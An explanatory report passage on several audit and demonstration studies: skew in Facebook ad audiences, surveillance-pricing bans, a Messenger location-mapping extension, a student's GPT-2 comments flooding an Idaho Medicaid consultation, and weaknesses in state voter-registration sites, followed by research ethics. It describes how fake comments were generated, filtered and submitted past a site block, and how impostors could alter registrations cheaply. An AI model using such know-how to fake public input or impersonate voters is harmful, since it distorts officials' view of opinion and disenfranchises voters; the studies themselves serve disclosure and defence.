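| White voters, Lookalike | 73% | 71% |
| White voters, Special Ad | 83% | 81% |

Facebook's Special Ad audience tool, designed to prevent discrimination, was about as skewed as the ordinary one. The share of Black voters rose further, to as much as 97% in one Special Ad audience, when the uploaded people had typically Black names or lived in mostly Black ZIP codes. The pattern did not hold for Asian voters. In 2021, Special Ad audiences built from Asian voters were only 36% to 44% Asian, not far above the 33% an even selection would have given.

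As with the tutoring prices, leaving race out did not make the outcome equal. People of the same race often visit similar websites and have friends of the same race, so software that looks for similar users can end up sorting by race. Zang offers this as a likely explanation but could not test it from outside the company.

He also examined the categories that Facebook offered to advertisers. In August 2020 the company removed "African American (US)" and similar labels, a step that The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) called a "huge reversal". But advertisers could still choose "African-American Culture", which was more precise. In North Carolina, the old label had reached about 150,000 Black and 428,000 white voters, while the remaining one reached 142,000 Black and 109,000 white voters.

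In a summary for Brookings, a Washington research institute, Zang wrote that Facebook's racial and ethnic options had become "even more accurate". His figures support that only for Black users. "Asian American Culture" reached 1,400 Asian voters and 18,000 white voters, which made it much less accurate than the label it replaced.

Zang's audit covered estimated audiences in one state and did not measure who saw actual ads. It shows what an advertiser could do with the tools, on purpose or by accident, but not how often this happened. Zang urged Facebook to measure the racial makeup of audiences and warn advertisers when they were skewed. He cited Airbnb as a precedent. In 2020 it began a project to study racial gaps by having a contractor judge users' perceived race from their names and photos.

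Zang reports several changes that Facebook made under earlier pressure, but no reply from the company to his results. Gizmodo later reported that Facebook stopped letting advertisers target by race and religion after the Justice Department stepped in. It also described a newer study in which Facebook's software appeared to choose an ad's audience based on the people pictured in it. A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had invested in technology to address the issue.

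### Personalized pricing in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have since turned to first-degree price discrimination, or "surveillance pricing", in which companies use personal data to set individual prices. It is still uncertain how often companies charge someone more this way. Spivack (2026), in *The Price is Right*, writes that personalization most commonly takes the form of discounts and loyalty offers, and that the FTC probably abandoned a broad study of the practice in 2025. New York State already requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, and the European Union has a similar disclosure rule. Outright bans are newer. When New York's legislature passed one in June 2026, the state was about to become the third to ban individualized prices for certain products, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*.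 Seattle adopted a ban in October, and New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for another on November 12, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, as Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. Two days later the city's bill still awaited the mayor's signature, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026), while a draft FTC policy from August would require only disclosure, and only in some circumstances. Many of the bills exempt price differences that reflect real differences in regional costs, so even a strict ban might allow regional prices like the Princeton Review's.

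## Studies that show a harm is possible

A demonstration study, like Sweeney's identification of Governor Weld, needs only one convincing case. Unlike the price audits, it doesn't produce a rate, so finding out how often people exploit a weakness requires other evidence, such as server logs or complaints. A failed attempt proves little, because someone more skilled might succeed.

### The Facebook Messenger map

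From its launch in 2011, Facebook's Messenger app for Android attached the sender's location to every message unless the sender changed the settings. The iPhone version asked for permission first. Android users saw a notice when they installed the app, but after that, the only sign that they were sharing their location was a small blue icon. Anyone in the conversation could tap a message to see where it came from, including members of a group chat who were not the sender's Facebook friends. The technology site CNET pointed this out in 2012, but users hardly reacted and Facebook did not change the default.

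Aran Khanna, a Harvard junior, wanted to know whether Facebook Messenger users were unaware that they were sharing their locations or just didn't mind. In his paper *Facebook's Privacy Incident Response* (2015), he describes a Chrome extension he wrote to collect the locations attached to a user's Messenger conversations and plot them on a map. A user could already find these locations by opening the messages one at a time, but several weeks of them together, each accurate to about a meter, showed a person's routine. Khanna could work out where people lived and when they had class, according to SC Magazine's *Chrome extension creates map of Facebook users' precise locations*.

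Khanna released the extension with a blog post on May 26, 2015. He expected the public to keep ignoring the issue, but the post spread around the world within two days. He counted 178 news stories by June 5 and more than 85,000 downloads in all. He treated these numbers as measures of public concern, but they are rough measures, since some people may have installed the map out of curiosity about their friends. Some people who downloaded the extension also never saw it work, because he switched the map off after two days and downloads continued.

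Facebook responded in stages, by Khanna's account:

- **May 27:** His future manager at Facebook, where he was about to start a summer internship, phoned and asked him not to speak to the press.
- **May 28:** The company asked him to disable the extension, and he did so within the hour.
- **May 29:** Facebook stopped sending location data to web browsers and withdrew the internship.
- **June 4:** Facebook announced a new version of Messenger that shared a location only if the user chose to.

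The browser change was almost certainly a response to Khanna, because it cut off the data his extension used and left the phone app unchanged. The cause of the June 4 change is less clear. Matt Steinfeld, a Facebook spokesman, said the company had been working on a Messenger update for months before it heard of the extension, and that nobody could make such a change in a week. In the week of the release, a spokesperson had already told SC Magazine that improvements were coming soon. That supports Facebook's account, but the company could also have been hurrying to finish under pressure. The publicity may have affected the timing or design of the update, but finding out would require Facebook's internal records.

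Even after the update, locations that people had already shared stayed visible in the phone app, and anyone who kept the old version continued to share their location.

Khanna concluded that a company may need enough public attention before it fixes a reported privacy problem. He compared 2012, when the problem got little attention and Facebook made no changes, with 2015, when it got a lot of attention and Facebook made substantial changes. The comparison gives his conclusion some support, but Facebook's plans could have changed for other reasons in those three years.

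Both sides agree that Facebook withdrew Khanna's internship offer three days before he was due to start, but they differ on whether the problem lay in Messenger or in what he did about it. *Harvard student loses Facebook internship after exposing privacy flaw* (Snyder, 2015) emphasizes the exposure. Facebook told Khanna that he had broken its user agreement by "scraping" the site, or collecting data from it with a program. The company's head of human resources also emailed him that his post fell short of the "high ethical standards" expected of interns. He spent the summer at a startup instead.

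### Machine-written comments on a Medicaid plan

US federal agencies ask for public comments before adopting a rule and must consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all websites alike. Analysts later traced most of them to programs that swapped synonyms within a template, which leaves a pattern that other software can detect. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, wanted to know whether a language model would also leave a detectable pattern. He had learned how much advocacy groups value the comment period and wanted agencies to understand how easily someone could abuse it, according to The Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020).

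For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), Weiss chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to require some recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to report their work to keep their coverage. The comments mattered because courts had blocked similar plans in three other states after officials failed to consider public objections.

Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on comments about similar plans elsewhere. He read 2,082 of the comments it generated and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant. Between October 26 and 30, 2019, his program submitted all of them to the federal government's Medicaid website. The site began to block submissions from his computer after the first 897, but the rest still got through. His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the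 site received during the consultation.

He then tested whether people could tell machine-written comments from human ones. Of 198 people who completed an online survey, 108 passed a screening test with obviously incoherent examples. Each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 machine-written ones and 50 that other people had submitted. They were right 49.63% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They judged most comments to be human, including 69% of the machine-written ones and 67% of the others.

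Weiss threw out about half of what he read, so the result applies to comments that a person had selected. He thought software could make the selection but didn't test that. His respondents spent about 13.5 seconds on each comment and were not Medicaid officials, who might notice a mistake about the program. They saw only the text, whereas an agency can also check when a comment arrived and where it came from.

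Weiss had ended each comment with one of ten short codes so that officials could find it. On Monday, November 4, the first business day after the consultation closed, he told the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, what he had done. He gave the agency a list of his comments and formally withdrew them all. The agency supported removing them from consideration.

That is the only official action clearly due to the study. Weiss also recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and suggested confirming each comment by email or phone. It is unclear whether any agency adopted either measure because of him. A Senate subcommittee had published its own report on abuse of the comment process two days before he submitted his first comment, and that report could have prompted later reforms instead.

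The study is now outdated as a test of technology. Weiss's model had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is tiny by current standards. Any leading model of 2026 can write a coherent comment on request, so nobody would now have to discard half of the comments.

How much this matters depends on how agencies use comments. Because a consultation is not a vote, a thousand letters that repeat one argument should count for little more than the first. This helps explain why legal scholars writing some years after Weiss concluded, in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, that such comments were not yet a crisis, though they urged agencies to adopt safeguards. False testimony is harder to deal with because officials can't quickly check it. One of Weiss's comments, for example, was written as if by a social worker with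 more than 35 years of experience. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that fraudsters could use AI to invent whole groups of stakeholders and distort officials' view of public opinion. It is unclear how many machine-written comments federal agencies received in 2025 and 2026, or how many they caught.

### State voter registration websites

In June 2016 some Republican voters in Riverside County, California, went to vote in a primary election and learned that they were no longer registered as Republicans. The district attorney confirmed that someone had used voters' personal details to change their party on the state's website. The state had not kept enough records to trace the culprit.

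In *Voter Identity Theft* (2017), Sweeney, Yoo and Zang asked whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. With help from that summer's interns, they looked for official websites where voters could change their registration and found them for 35 states and Washington, D.C. They recorded what each site required as proof of identity, usually a name and date of birth with a driver's license number, part of a Social Security number or an address. They then found that an outsider could obtain those details for all 36 sites from public records, commercial data brokers or stolen data, so the well-known figure of 35 states covers every state where they found such a site.

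An impostor could, for example, submit a false change of address. The real voter might turn up at her usual polling place, find her name missing and receive a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked it. In 24 states, a provisional ballot cast in the wrong precinct did not count. Sweeney and her coauthors estimated that an attacker could submit false changes for 1% of the voters on all 36 sites for between $10,081 and $24,926. These modeled costs exclude programming, and nobody knows how many changes would have gone through.

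The researchers stopped before the last step on each site, so they never submitted a change. They tested automation only on separate websites where voters look up their polling place. They said they had not investigated whether anyone had exploited the weakness, so they did not claim that it had affected the 2016 election.

Election officials thought the study was overblown. In CyberScoop's *Election officials criticize Harvard study of voter registration vulnerabilities*, Connie Lawson, Indiana's secretary of state, called the research incomplete and inaccurate. She and Judd Choate, Colorado's elections director, said that in their states a person reviews every change and the office mails a notice to the new address. Choate added that Colorado's system had recently cut off a state election official within minutes for looking up too many voters. Neither state had seen a fraudulent online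 address change since it introduced online registration in 2010. Choate also argued that the weakness had nothing to do with the internet, since an impostor could send in a paper form with the same details.

The authors had already addressed some of these points. They had shown drafts to the national associations of state election officials and made what Choate called "substantial changes, including to the title." The published paper discusses state safeguards at length, based on what officials told them in August 2017. Ten states said they logged changes so that they could reverse them, and six said they mailed notices to voters. The authors replied to the point about human review by saying that staff might notice a sudden surge but miss a small number of false changes spread over time. They agreed that paper forms have the same weakness, but calculated that postage would make an attack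 by mail about thirty times as expensive, and said that election offices would notice 1.5 million extra forms.

The authors showed that an outsider could submit a convincing request, while the officials correctly described what happens to a request afterward. Only a test that tracked false requests through to the voter rolls could show how many would succeed, and nobody could run one safely without the states' cooperation. The officials' point that they had seen no such fraud is stronger for a state with detailed logs, like Colorado, than for California in 2016. Fortier and Weil, writing for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, called the concern serious in *Statement on Vulnerabilities in Online Voter Registration Systems*, but wanted states to strengthen their security and keep online registration.

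Few changes can be traced to the study. California began keeping better logs in 2017, but that was after the Riverside case and before the paper. By August 2017 a Nebraska government website had stopped revealing driver's license numbers, a leak the authors had noticed during their research, though they don't say whether they had reported it. Sweeney later presented the findings to Congress in written testimony.

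### VoteFlare

After the voter study, Sweeney challenged her students to look for technical solutions, according to the Shorenstein Center. A project in the spring 2020 session of her course Gov 1430 became VoteFlare, a free service that checks a voter's registration on the state's website and alerts the voter if it changes, as The Harvard Crimson (2020) reported.

The pilot began in Georgia on December 18, 2020, less than three weeks before two runoff elections that would decide control of the US Senate. Advocates had just sued over what they considered the wrongful removal of nearly 200,000 Georgia voters from the rolls, according to Axios' *New tool watches for voter purges ahead of Georgia runoffs* (2020). The danger differed from the one in the 2016 study because the state itself had made the changes. VoteFlare can help with both because it checks only whether a voter's record has changed.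 But it can't prevent a change, and it helps only people who sign up, who are probably more attentive than most voters.

The service continued after the pilot. Governing's *Election Tech Monitors Voter Records, Helps Secure Midterms* describes it as a tool for a midterm election, probably in 2022, and also covers a separate tool for election officials from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. VoteFlare was sending text alerts in September 2024, when its project manager spoke to a reporter for Marketplace's *VoteFlare's mission to upgrade voter communication* (2024). After that year's election, the Public Interest Tech Lab was still offering the service in a press release that also asked for funding. It is unclear whether the service still worked in 2026, after Sweeney's Harvard appointment ended.

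### The ethics of testing live systems

None of the three projects had the consent of everyone it affected. Anyone who had sent a message to a user of Khanna's extension could appear on the map without knowing it. Those locations were already available to the recipient, but the extension made it much easier to follow someone. Khanna's paper mentions no ethics review. Weiss's survey respondents agreed to take part and earned a dollar or two, but neither the Medicaid officials who received his comments nor the people of Idaho had agreed to anything. For several days, more than half of the public record on Idahoans' health insurance was fake.

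Sweeney and her colleagues took the least risk because they did not alter the voter rolls, but this also gave officials their best objection. Weiss went further and got stronger proof, since nobody could deny that the site had accepted his comments. A researcher can sometimes avoid this trade-off by asking the head of an agency for permission and keeping the test secret from the staff who handle submissions, but Weiss does not mention asking.

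Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. Khanna does not mention warning Facebook, although the company had known of the complaint since 2012. Weiss notified the agency about six weeks before his paper came out. Election officials saw drafts of the voter study, but the authors were still collecting the officials' answers in August 2017 and published in early September, which left little time to fix anything.

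Several people asked Sweeney and her colleagues not to publish. They answered that silence would leave the weakness in place, protect attackers and give officials false confidence, and that they themselves would look irresponsible if an attack came to light later. This is a good argument for publishing the finding, but a weaker one for publishing every detail. The paper lists prices and types of sources in more detail than most voters or legislators need, and the authors could have sent that part to the states privately. They did hold back their data. Papers in the journal normally link to their data, but this one has only "To be announced" in that place. All three authors had editorial posts at the journal and recused themselves from the paper's review.

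Weiss warned readers not to repeat his experiment and wrote that he was not offering a how-to guide. The investigation plan on the same subject in Technology Science lists his study as completed and proposes another with machine-written comments for a federal site, which fits poorly with his warning. Weiss also opposed criminal penalties for such submissions, arguing that they would stop researchers and do little against anonymous attackers.

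Lawson raised a different risk, that exaggerated reports of weaknesses can damage public confidence in elections. Demonstration studies are especially prone to this. Someone who hears that impostors could change registrations in 35 states may conclude that impostors did change them, and the authors mention only near the end of a very long paper that they had not looked for actual attacks.
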